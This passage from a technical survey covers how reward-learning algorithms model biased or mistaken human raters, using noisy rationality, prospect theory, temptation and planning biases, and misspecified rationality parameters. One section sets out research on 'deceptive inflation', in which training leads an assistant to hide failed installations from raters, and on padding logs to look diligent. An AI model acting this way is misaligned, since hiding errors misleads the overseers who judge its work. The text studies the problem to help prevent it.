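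Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, did this on a far larger scale. They collected choices between pairs of gambles for 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They fitted each model on about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others. Many of the models kept the noisy-rationality formula and changed only how people value a gamble. With x for a payoff and p for its probability, four of the models were:

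| Model | What it allows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, Σ u(x)·p | People may value money unevenly, through a function u | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, Σ u(x)·π(p) | People may also distort probabilities, through a function π | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | People may use different versions of u and π for different problems | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted neural network | The choice may depend on both gambles in any way | 84.8% |

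Accuracy is how often the model picks the gamble that most people picked. It improved most when the model let one gamble affect how people see the other, which noisy rationality with fixed rewards rules out. The mixture kept nearly all of that improvement and is much easier to interpret. For example, one of its two functions for money makes losses count for more than equal gains.

When Peterson and colleagues used only as much data as earlier experiments had, models designed by psychologists and economists predicted better than the flexible networks. With the full dataset, the flexible networks did better. A small study of rater bias should therefore compare a few simple models instead of searching for the best possible one.

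A pattern isn't necessarily an error just because accounting for it helps predict people's choices. Someone who turns down a risky gamble with a higher average payoff may just dislike risk. Apart from the dominated gambles, most of these problems have no provable right answer.

The remaining check is whether the fitted parameters hold for other groups of people. Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings with new participants and 1,000 new problems. But Thomas and colleagues compared this online data with choices by 446 people in laboratories at two Israeli universities, and found that a neural network fitted to the laboratory choices was typically off by 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems and by 17 points on the online ones.

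Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were noisier. They adjusted the laboratory model by assuming that 28% of online participants guessed and that the others' log-odds were 62% as large, which is equivalent to a lower β. If 90% of laboratory participants would choose a gamble, the adjusted model predicts that 72% of online participants would. The adjustment reduced the typical error from 17 points to 12. The 28% is the value that makes the model fit best, not an observed rate of guessing. The two groups also came from different countries and saw different gambles, which could explain part of the gap.

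### How many answers are needed?

Let p be the true rate at which people choose an option, and n the number of independent answers. The standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

To measure a rate of 75% with a standard error of 3 percentage points, an experiment needs a sample size of 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.03², or about 208. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 69% to 81%.

A bias is usually measured as a difference between two rates, such as how often people pick an answer when it is the longer one versus the shorter one. Both rates add uncertainty to the difference. If separate people answer in each condition and both rates are near 75%, a standard error of 3 points on the difference requires about 417 answers per condition, or 834 in total. Testing the same people in both conditions usually takes fewer answers, because stable differences between people partly cancel.

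These figures assume independent answers, but most studies ask each person many questions, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each person gives m answers, and the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 answers per person and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the study needs about 604 answers from 30 people instead of 208 answers. A ρ of 0.1, which is not extreme, means that individual people's rates vary around the average of 75% with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. At a ρ of 0.3, the study needs about 1,400 answers from 70 people.

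Asking each person more questions can't make up for having too few people. At a ρ of 0.1, even an unlimited number of answers from ten people gives no more information than 100 independent answers. By the same formula, the 1,812 answers in Knox and colleagues' study would be equivalent to about 400 independent ones. Dandekar and colleagues avoided the problem by analyzing each person's average answer, which gave them 46 independent values per group.

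### Would paid raters make the same errors?

Knox and colleagues expressed the rewards in dollars but paid everyone a flat $5, so participants' pay didn't depend on their answers. Participants may have judged the van by the rewards they had learned or as they would judge any driver. For example, someone might want the van to avoid the sheep out of concern for the animal. Peterson and colleagues tied the payment to the participant's choice in one randomly selected gamble, which gives people a reason to take every choice seriously.

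A bonus for choosing well may make participants more careful than raters normally are, so a study that offers one could underestimate carelessness. Developers can pay raters for correct votes only on gold questions, which have known answers.

The tasks are also very different from rating AI answers. A few moves on a grid fit on one screen and take seconds to watch, while a chatbot's answer can run to several pages that a tired rater will skim. A bias towards length can't arise when both segments have the same number of moves. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and less stable ones when they judge political neutrality or emotional support. An experimenter who assigns a reward replaces these harder judgements with the easier kind, so the results may be least informative where raters are most likely to go wrong.

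Study participants aren't typical of paid raters either. Knox and colleagues accepted only Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with an approval rating of at least 99%, then discarded 65% of them. Professional raters may have more training and practice, but they work longer shifts and may have learned which answers their employer likes. The difference between the laboratory and online data suggests that at least β has to be measured again for each group. A developer could use gold questions to check whether the size and direction of raters' errors match those in the original experiment.

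## How can a bias be written into the model of the person?

A designer who has measured a bias can usually keep the noisy-rationality formula and change what goes into it. The person still makes random errors governed by β, but now chooses by a distorted version of the reward:

P(c) ∝ exp(β·r̃(c))

Here r̃(c) is how good option c seems to the person when choosing. It can differ from the true reward r(c) because the person overrates a feature such as length, has false beliefs about the option's consequences, or plans badly.

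The invented raters unknowingly reward length, so they judge answers by r̃ = r + b·length, with b = 1. Answer A is actually better than answer B by 1, but B is 2 units longer, so B seems better to them by 1. An algorithm that knows b subtracts the 2 points B gained from its extra length and infers from their votes that A is better by 1.

If the designer doesn't know b, the algorithm can treat it as one more unknown and apply Bayes' rule to the reward and the bias together:

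P(r, b | answers) ∝ P(answers | r, b) · P(r) · P(b)

If b could be anything from 0 to 1, these votes show only that A is between 1 point worse and 1 point better than B.

### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applied this recipe to people who give in to temptation. It used hyperbolic discounting, a model from psychology in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + k·d) of its full value. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person would rather have $100 now. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 today. On day 30, the person switches and takes the $100.

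Their main example is a small grid town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Alice values the café at 10 and donuts at 6, with k = 1 and d counted in steps. The nearer donut shop is 4 steps away, the other is 5 and the café is 7. The café counts for 10/8 = 1.25 and the nearer donuts for 6/5 = 1.2, so she sets off for the café. Her route passes the other donut shop. After four steps, that shop is 1 step away and counts for 3, while the café is 3 steps away and counts for 2.5, so she goes in and eats donuts.

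Alice is what economists call naive, because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. Evans and colleagues describe both with one equation for the expected value of taking action a in situation s:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + k·d) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

U is the undiscounted reward, d is the delay from the moment of planning, and E is the average over the next situation s′ and next action a′. The person picks actions by noisy rationality with EU in place of the reward. The two types differ only in how they predict a′. Alice assumes she will choose it with the delay at d + 1, still counted from now, while Beth knows the delay will be back at 0 when she chooses.

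Alice's route is hard to explain without temptation. If she had wanted donuts, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had wanted the café, she wouldn't have turned off. Under noisy rationality, some of her steps can only be random mistakes. The temptation model can explain every step, as long as she values the café more than donuts but not too much more.

The difference matters most over several outings. In one example, a person eats donuts twice and takes Beth's detour to the café once. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' algorithm, which jointly infers tastes, beliefs, k and the amount of noise, gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café.

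False beliefs can be modeled the same way. The algorithm gives the simulated person a set of probabilities, such as the chance that a noodle shop is open, and averages the expected value over them. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have taken her detour because she was heading there and didn't know it was closed. Alice may have gone to the farther donut shop because she didn't know about the nearer one, or because she likes the farther one better.

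Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café, then asked them to rate explanations of the two routes. People found temptation the most plausible explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation the most plausible explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people, who had not seen the earlier trips, more often wrote that the walker had a false belief or preferred one shop to the other. The algorithm and these people agreed on the three most likely explanations of each route.

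The evidence from the three outings is weaker. Of 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which Evans and colleagues compare with the algorithm's 59%. They give a 95% margin of 7 points, but that is about one standard error for a sample of 50, so the margin should be about 14. The result is compatible with an even split. The percentages also measure different things, because the 59% is the algorithm's confidence rather than a share of people. Agreement with human judges does not prove that an inference is right either, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

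### Biases in planning

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, extended the approach to a whole family of biases. They began with the Bellman equation, which defines how a faultless planner values a situation s:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·(r + γ·V(s′))

For each action, the planner averages over the situations s′ that might follow, adding the immediate reward r to the value of being in s′. The discount factor γ sets how much the future counts, and the value of s is the average for the best action. Each bias is a change to one part of the equation:

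| Bias | Change to the equation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Replace the maximum with a noisily rational choice | The person sometimes picks worse actions |
| Short-sightedness | Lower γ, or stop planning after h steps | Distant rewards count for little or nothing |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Divide r + V(s′) by 1 + k·V(s′) | Rewards now count for more than rewards later |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by exp(ω·(r + γ·V(s′))) and rescale | Good outcomes seem likelier if ω is positive, bad ones if it is negative |
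| Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n and rescale | The likeliest outcome seems almost certain if n is large |
| Loss aversion | Shrink large gains and losses, then multiply losses by c | Losses weigh more than gains if c is above 1 |
| Attention to extremes | Replace the sum of rewards with something closer to their maximum | The best moment matters, not the total |

For example, an optimist with ω = 1 who faces an even chance of an outcome worth 1 or 0 acts as if the better outcome had a 73% chance.

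### When a bias makes behaviour more revealing

Chan and colleagues found that some biases make a person's behaviour more informative than faultless behaviour, provided the algorithm's model of the person includes them. They had expected biased people to be harder to learn from.

Suppose a restaurant worth 10 is three blocks beyond a café, and an algorithm has to infer whether the café is worth 2 or 6. A patient person walks to the restaurant in both cases, so watching them doesn't show which value is right. A short-sighted person multiplies the value of a reward by 0.7 for every extra block, so the restaurant seems worth only 10 × 0.7³, or about 3.4. They enter the café if it is worth 6 and walk past it if it is worth 2. If the algorithm's model of the person includes this discount, it can infer the café's value from a single walk.

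To see how common this is, Chan and colleagues simulated biased people in 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. The algorithm observed up to 30 steps, then assigned a probability to each of 64 possible reward functions. They scored it by the probability it gave to the true one. For every bias except loss aversion, there was at least one strength at which the algorithm learned more from the biased person than from a faultless planner. It learned the most from optimism with ω = 3.16.

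They picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, though, and many other strengths made learning harder. The best setting for the "illusion of control" was n = 0.1, which makes an 80% chance seem like 53%. A person with this setting underestimates their control, which is the opposite of the bias the parameter is named after.

They also simulated a driver who wants to merge between two cars while keeping up speed. The algorithm had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed. A driver who planned seven time steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the algorithm typically gave the correct weight a probability of 25%, the same as guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road if the weight on speed was high enough, and the typical probability rose to 50%.

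Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but didn't test this on people. Such training would be risky for anyone who also wants to copy the demonstrations.

### What it costs to assume noisy rationality

In the same simulations, a bias did much more damage when the algorithm didn't model it. Chan and colleagues compared an algorithm that used the correct model of each bias with one that assumed noisy rationality throughout. The loss from the wrong assumption was far larger than the differences between biases. In some cases the algorithm would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior.

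This can happen in the café example. Suppose the algorithm is given the café's value, 6, and initially assigns equal probabilities to the restaurant being worth 10 or 5. The true value is 10, but the short-sighted person enters the café. At β = 1, noisy rationality gives this choice a probability of 2% if the restaurant is worth 10 and 73% if it is worth 5. The algorithm therefore raises the probability of the wrong value, 5, to 98%. If its model of the person had included the short-sightedness, it would have predicted that the person would enter the café in either case, and the probability of the wrong value would have risen only to 51%.

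However, Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 in the algorithm that assumed noisy rationality, so it treated most choices as strong evidence. A lower β would have limited the damage. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β helps even when errors are systematic, so this comparison probably overstates what a designer would lose by keeping the simple formula and fitting β.

A model of the bias can help even if it isn't exact. In many of the simulations, an algorithm that assumed the right bias at the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. It also helped to assume the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a low γ for a person who in fact stopped planning after a few steps. But each simulated person had a single bias, and the algorithm started with at least a roughly correct model of it.

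### Attitudes to risk

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, describes how people choose between gambles. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, used it to help robots predict what people will do. In their version, people distort both payoffs and probabilities:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and −λ·(−x)^α′ for losses

w(p) = p^τ / (p^τ + (1 − p)^τ)^(1/τ)

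With α below 1, the difference between $100 and $110 feels smaller than the difference between $0 and $10. With λ above 1, a loss feels larger than a gain of the same size. With τ below 1, small probabilities seem larger than they are and large ones seem smaller. Losses have their own τ. The model then weights the distorted payoffs by the distorted probabilities and puts the result into the noisy-rationality formula.

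In an online study, 50 people chose which of two cup towers to build with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most people chose the stable tower, whereas noisy rationality predicts that at least half will choose the unstable one, whatever the value of β.

Prospect theory can account for this, but only with suitable parameters. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates were α = 0.88 and τ = 0.61 for gains. With these values, the unstable tower seems worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so the theory also predicts the wrong choice. With α = 0.5 and undistorted probabilities, the values are 2.0 and 4.5, so it predicts the right one. Kwon and colleagues fitted the parameters to people's choices and then measured how closely the model reproduced those same choices.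 With two towers, the data are a single percentage, and a model with five extra parameters can match almost any percentage.

False beliefs could also explain the result. The participants learned the odds from videos, only one of which showed the unstable tower standing. A participant who believed its chance of standing was 19% instead of 20% would have been right to prefer the stable tower.

In a second study, ten people built towers with a real robot arm, which was meant to avoid reaching for the cup they wanted. People chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot that used prospect theory predicted this, and people finished significantly faster with it than with the robot that assumed noisy rationality, which kept getting in their way. Predicting the cautious choice was therefore useful, but a simple rule that people prefer stable towers would have made the same prediction.

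Kwon and colleagues also asked 30 people whether they would drive through a yellow light, at the risk of a $500 ticket, or stop and pay a fine for returning a rental car late. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and driving on had the better expected payoff. When the expected rewards of the two choices were far apart, 93% of answers were optimal. Risk attitudes therefore seem to matter mainly for close decisions. Some respondents may also have wanted to avoid running a red light for reasons other than the ticket, in which case stopping was not a mistake.

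All of this work predicts a person's actions from known rewards. To learn a reward function, an algorithm has to infer the rewards from the actions, and the distortions are also unknown.

### Raters who see only part of what the AI did

A rater who reads a chatbot's summary of ten web pages usually hasn't read the pages. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such a rater as noisily rational about what they believe happened:

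P(o over o′) = σ(β·(E[G | o] − E[G | o′]))

Here o and o′ are what the rater sees of each behaviour, G is the total reward of what actually happened, and E[G | o] is the average of G over everything the rater thinks could have happened, given o. As before, σ is the logistic curve.

In their example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can let the error message appear or use a command that hides it. An empty log could therefore mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reward is 0 for not trying, −5 for a visible failure and −6 for a hidden one. A trusting rater who sees an empty log and puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% values the log at −0.6. At β = 1, this rater prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 99% of the time, although the hidden failure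 is worse. The preference reverses only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

The rater has reasoned sensibly from the log. But standard RLHF treats the votes as judgements of what happened, so it rewards hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where training makes the system look better by making raters overestimate it more. If raters instead assume that an empty log means the assistant skipped the work, the assistant learns to print long logs that nobody wants, to prove that it did the job. They call this overjustification. They prove that at least one of these two problems must occur when the same events always look the same to the rater and training on such votes leads to worse behaviour than training on the true reward.

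An algorithm given the rater's beliefs can partly correct for them. In the example, it could work out that the average over hidden failures and untried installations is −0.6, but not whether the two are worth −6 and 0 or, say, 3 and −1, because both pairs have the same weighted average. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and show how to calculate it from the rater's beliefs and the structure of the task. In some tasks, other comparisons separate the outcomes and remove the ambiguity, but in others it remains however many votes the algorithm collects. Some reward functions that fit every vote then lead to worse behaviour than making no correction would.

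Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of the software example with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three cases. In theory, the votes did not determine the answer in one of those three, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward, but the proof covers only tasks without ambiguity.

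Writing down a real rater's beliefs is much harder, because nobody reading a log assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In a well-known case from 2017, people watching a video of a simulated robot sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the algorithm's model of these people includes this mistake, the algorithm can credit their approval to grasping rather than to the hand's position.

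Nobody has a full list of the features that people use, either. Lang and Forré show that a substitute list can be enough if a linear formula translates it into the person's features while preserving what the person believes about each observation. They propose taking the substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model, perhaps after prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, but they report no experiments. The model would have to recognise what really happened and represent what a person would miss. Lang and Forré call the second requirement the most speculative part of their proposal, because a model that imitates a person's answers may not imitate the person internally.

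### Raters who misjudge what the AI can do

A rater can see everything that happened and still be wrong about what would happen next. The regret model assumes that people judge a clip as if the best possible play would follow. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume that the rater judges it by the play they expect from the particular system. In their formal model, the rater compares the advantage of each action under this imagined policy.

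Suppose raters compare two clips of a car, one on a short road along a cliff and the other on a long road away from it. After the clips end, a faultless driver would collect a further reward of 10 on the cliff road and 8 on the long road. A clumsy driver has a 10% chance of going over the edge, for a reward of −50, so its expected reward on the cliff road is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the clips are otherwise equal and β = 1, raters who think the car is faultless choose the cliff road 88% of the time, while raters who think it is clumsy choose it 2% of the time, although both groups want the same thing. If the car is clumsy, the first group's choices will train it to drive along the cliff.

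Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge by what the system will be able to do after training. They prove that, under simplified conditions, misjudging the value of one action by δ reduces total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ). This bound is loose, since at γ = 0.99 it is 100 times the misjudgement.

They also trained simulated agents in a grid with cliffs. Each agent took a random action a fixed share of the time, and simulated raters held different beliefs about that share. Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of four cases. When the agent never acted randomly, accurate raters produced an average reward of 7.9, and the other raters produced 3.5 or less. When it acted randomly half the time, accurate raters produced −7.4, and raters who assumed it never did so produced −8.5. But when it acted randomly 10% of the time, raters who wrongly assumed it never did so produced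 3.1, and accurate raters only 1.5, so correcting a rater's beliefs doesn't always improve the trained system.

In their study with people, participants who watched a video of a crash favoured cautious driving more than those who watched a video of good driving, which supports the idea that such beliefs affect votes. Before voting, participants wrote down which skills the car still needed. GPT-4 scored these comments for how safe the car seemed, and the scores were lower for participants who had watched the crash. This suggests that the videos changed beliefs about the car. However, the scores don't provide each participant's estimate of how likely the car is to fail, which an algorithm would need to correct the votes.

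### What a richer model costs

Every distortion adds at least one parameter that someone has to measure. Noisy rationality has one parameter, while the prospect-theory model has six, each of which needs its own kind of question. The tower choices, for example, contain no losses, so they can't help estimate λ. A model of what raters believe needs a probability for each outcome that could lie behind each observation. Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with too little data could overfit the extra parameters to chance patterns in a few people's answers.

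Modelling biases also takes more computation. An algorithm that infers a person's reward function has to work out how that person would behave under each candidate. With Chan and colleagues' 64 reward functions, it has to solve 64 planning problems per world. If it also has to consider every combination of ten strengths of short-sightedness and ten of optimism, that rises to 6,400. Evans and colleagues could check every combination because their town was tiny.

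Biases also interact, so a designer can't always measure one while ignoring the rest. Suppose a person discounts value by a factor of 0.7 per block and also believes, wrongly, that the distant restaurant is open only half the time. The restaurant, worth 10, then seems worth 1.7 from three blocks away. A designer who models only the discounting will estimate a factor of 0.56 per block, which reproduces this value. But for an equally good restaurant that is one block away and obviously open, the model predicts a perceived value of 5.6, when the person actually sees it as worth 7. The designer would discover the mistake only by testing the model at another distance or on a restaurant that the person knows is open.

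## What does a wrong model of the person do to the learned reward?

Even with the noisy-rationality formula, a designer can model the person incorrectly by choosing the wrong β. Suppose an algorithm considers two reward functions, one that scores answer A higher by 1 and one that scores answer B higher by 1. A is better, but the rater slips and picks B. This vote multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong reward function by exp(β), which is about 1.6 at β = 0.5 and about 148 at β = 5.

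When the two candidates mirror each other like this, a correct vote cancels a mistaken one at any β, so the algorithm still picks the candidate that most votes support, and its only error is overconfidence. It can do worse when the candidates aren't symmetrical. Suppose it has to decide whether A is better by 3 or B is better by 0.1, and nine votes out of ten go to A. At β = 1, the votes favour the first possibility by 47 to 1. At β = 5, they favour the second by about 320 to 1, so the algorithm concludes that B is better. A rater with β = 5 would almost never vote for B if A were better by 3, so the single vote for B counts as strong evidence for the smaller gap. More votes in the same proportion would strengthen the wrong conclusion.

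### Trusting people too much or too little

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimating β should do more harm than underestimating it. In one, they claim that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate (one that makes the observed answers as probable as possible) whatever β the algorithm assumes, so a low β would do no harm. This claim is too strong. Its proof relies on the fact that no option has a higher true reward than the one a faultless person picks, but maximum likelihood compares reward functions, not options. If option A is really better than option B by 1, a vote for A is more probable under a reward function that makes A better by 3 than under the true one.

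They also argue that the algorithm becomes more confident as β rises. The proof only compares β = 0, where the algorithm keeps its prior, with the limit of infinite β, where a single choice can rule out a reward function. Confidence doesn't have to rise steadily in between. In the ten-vote example, the odds are even at about β = 2.7.

The remaining proposition is correct and explains most of the danger. If a person's choice falls short of the best option by d, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β·d). For a shortfall of 1, the limit is 37% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. The higher the assumed β, the more each mistake counts against the true reward function.

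The simulations are better evidence that a low β does little harm. Ghosal and colleagues used a grid of coloured squares, where an algorithm inferred the weight of each colour from five pieces of feedback. One version used a default β of 1, another used a β fitted beforehand on known rewards, and an ideal version used the simulated person's true β. The researchers scored each version by policy regret, where 0 means behaviour as good as the true reward function would produce and 1 means behaviour no better than random.

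When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted version had much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the ideal one. When people were more reliable than the default assumed, the default did almost as well as the others. Its weights were further from the true ones but led to similar behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't estimate β well to guess too low rather than too high.

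This advice suits a robot that only ranks routes, but it is riskier when a system weighs the learned reward against a known cost. Suppose 73% of customers prefer faster delivery, their β is 1, and the faster service costs 1.5 on the same scale. The correct reward gap is 1, so the service isn't worth the money. A designer who assumes β = 0.5 gets a gap of 2 and buys it. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because every candidate set of weights had the same overall size.

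### Fitting β to a biased person

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people who were noisily rational about a distorted version of the reward, so no positive β described them correctly. Some were short-sighted, some paid attention mainly to the best moment of a path, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic. The ideal algorithm now used an exact model of the bias.

For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for simulated people who were short-sighted or focused on extremes. When a person had both biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model of the biases. Fitting made no difference for optimists, and for the other biases too, regret was often much higher with a fitted β than with the correct model.

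Fitting can fail in two ways. With extreme optimism, no reward function reproduced the person's behaviour well under noisy rationality. Nearly every reward function did so when the person was extremely short-sighted, which left the algorithm with little evidence to distinguish between them. The fitted β also hardly changed from one assigned reward to the next, yet the learned reward was still worse than the ideal version's. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the learned reward is right.

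The effect also depends on the kind of feedback. Fitting β helped substantially when short-sighted people compared paths, but made little difference when they stopped the robot. Someone who misjudges how the world responds to actions may plan a poor demonstration but still be able to compare two finished paths.

### Choosing what to ask

Demonstrations normally rule out more reward functions than comparisons do, but Ghosal and colleagues found that this advantage holds only when β is high. An unreliable demonstrator takes many paths that give little information about the reward, while a comparison can be limited to two paths that differ in the relevant respect. At low β, comparisons were more informative even though the simulated person was equally reliable at both.

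People are rarely equally reliable across different kinds of feedback. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. An algorithm that assumed β was 1 for all three underestimated how reliable the comparisons were and chose worse questions, which noticeably reduced the quality of the learned reward. The advice to err on the low side when setting β therefore doesn't apply to choosing questions. In another simulation, where the default β was too high for every kind of feedback, the correct β mattered mainly for interpreting the answers.

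Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people. Each person was assigned five reward functions and gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each. The researchers made demonstrations difficult by having the controls slip. They fitted β on four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth. Compared with β = 1, the fitted value gave better results for demonstrations, similar results for comparisons and a particularly large improvement when the algorithm chose between the two types of feedback.

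If the five trials from each person correlate at 0.3, the study's 35 trials provide only about as much information as 16 independent ones. The study also built in the difference in difficulty that makes fitting β useful, and it didn't compare the fitted β with a cautious default such as 0.3. The results support adjusting β for hard tasks, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from calibrating β to each person.

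### When a small modelling error matters

A model that is wrong only about β still uses the right formula. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked what happens when the rest of the human model is wrong too. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over the person's choices, where p is the true probability of a choice and q is the model's. If a rater picks answer A 80% of the time and the model predicts 73%, the divergence is 0.013.

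Their pessimistic result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, they construct a person who stays within that tolerance of the model but whose learned reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

In Hong and colleagues' example, the action is a number between 0 and 1, and the unknown reward parameter θ determines which end of the range is better. The person is noisily rational, except that when θ is almost 0 they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around one action at the other end. Because the interval is so narrow, the divergence between the person's actual behavior and the model's prediction is tiny. Yet if the only demonstration falls inside the interval, the algorithm infers a θ near 1 when the truth is near 0. Hong and colleagues consider this coincidence unlikely in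 practice. The same error can't arise when the person compares two options, because there is no narrow interval to overvalue. If the divergence is 0.01, the true and predicted chances of choosing either option differ by at most about 7 percentage points.

The optimistic result is a bound:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

The constant c describes how strongly the person's choices respond to a change in the reward. Because the bound applies to the squared error, the divergence must fall to a quarter to halve the limit on the error.

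The bound requires that a single reward function fit the person's behaviour best, and that the behaviour be strongly log-concave, both in reality and in the model. This means that the logarithm of any action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a reward increases, it must not become more likely again as the reward increases further.

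Hong and colleagues give a small grid example where this fails. Going up in effect gives access to prizes worth θ and 10 − θ, and is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6. As θ increases, a perfectly rational person therefore goes up, then stops going up, then starts again.

### Does real feedback meet these conditions?

For a single comparison with one unknown gap, noisy rationality meets the second condition as long as the size of the gap is bounded. At β = 1, c is 0.20 for a bound of 1, 0.045 for a bound of 3 and 0.0066 for a bound of 5. The factor 2/c therefore grows from 10 to 44 to 300, and the guarantee soon becomes very weak.

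When there are several unknown weights, one comparison provides no information about features the two answers share. The condition then fails for each comparison alone, although a varied set of comparisons could meet it on average. Neural reward models don't meet it in general either, because their training penalty isn't convex.

Real people may not meet this condition either. A rater who guesses gives each answer with the same probability whatever the reward is, so c is 0 and the bound is infinite. Even the raters that Christiano and colleagues assumed, who answer 10% of questions at random, break the condition at β = 1 when they pick an answer that is worse by more than about 1.5. Checking the condition also requires knowing how the same person would answer if they wanted something else. We can't learn that from ordinary feedback, but we could by assigning people several different rewards.

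The bound can also be too loose to offer much protection. One example is the raters whose taste for length makes them see a gap of −1 where the true gap is 1. Noisy rationality predicts that 73% of them will choose the better answer, but only 27% do, a divergence of 0.46. If the true gap must lie between −1 and 1, these raters satisfy both conditions. The bound then allows a squared error of up to 20, while the actual squared error is 4, because the algorithm infers a gap of −1 instead of 1.

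Hong and colleagues calculate limits on the divergence for particular biases. If a person's discount factor is γ* and the model assumes γ, the divergence is at most

2·n·R·|γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

where n is the number of actions and R the largest reward. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500. A model that gives every action at least a 1% chance can never have a divergence above 4.6, so the formula is no use in this case.

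Their experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In three small grids, an agent could head for a distant goal of unknown value or take a nearby prize worth 1, with a 30% chance of slipping at each move. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred value rose gradually with the divergence. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from the flights of simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning.

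To model real behaviour, the researchers pooled flights by ten people and trained a program to imitate them. These people tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the imitated behaviour into a model of a near-optimal pilot, the inferred position improved steadily.

But this way of improving the model gives the algorithm more and more of the right answer. A psychologist who adds one correct bias and leaves out another may not progress as steadily. Each experiment also had a single unknown number to infer and used only demonstrations, so the results don't show what would happen with comparisons or a neural reward model.

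### Errors that leave the reward usable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the human model are harmless whatever the true reward function is. Their algorithm has unlimited demonstrations and finds a reward function that reproduces them exactly under its assumed human model. By the weaker of their two standards, an error is harmless if the learned reward leads to the same best policies as the true one. By the stricter standard, the learned reward must also put all policies in the same order as the true one.

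| Assumed human model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole order |
|---|---|---|
| Faultless choice | None | None, and even a correct model doesn't reveal the order |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

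Maximum causal entropy is a relative of noisy rationality in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random.

An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality can find the right policy even when that assumption is quite wrong, as long as the person's most frequent choice is the best one in every situation. For example, if a person takes the best of three actions 40% of the time and the others 35% and 25%, the algorithm will find the right policy even if these percentages don't follow the noisy-rationality formula. It won't find the right policy if a bias makes the second-best action the most common one.

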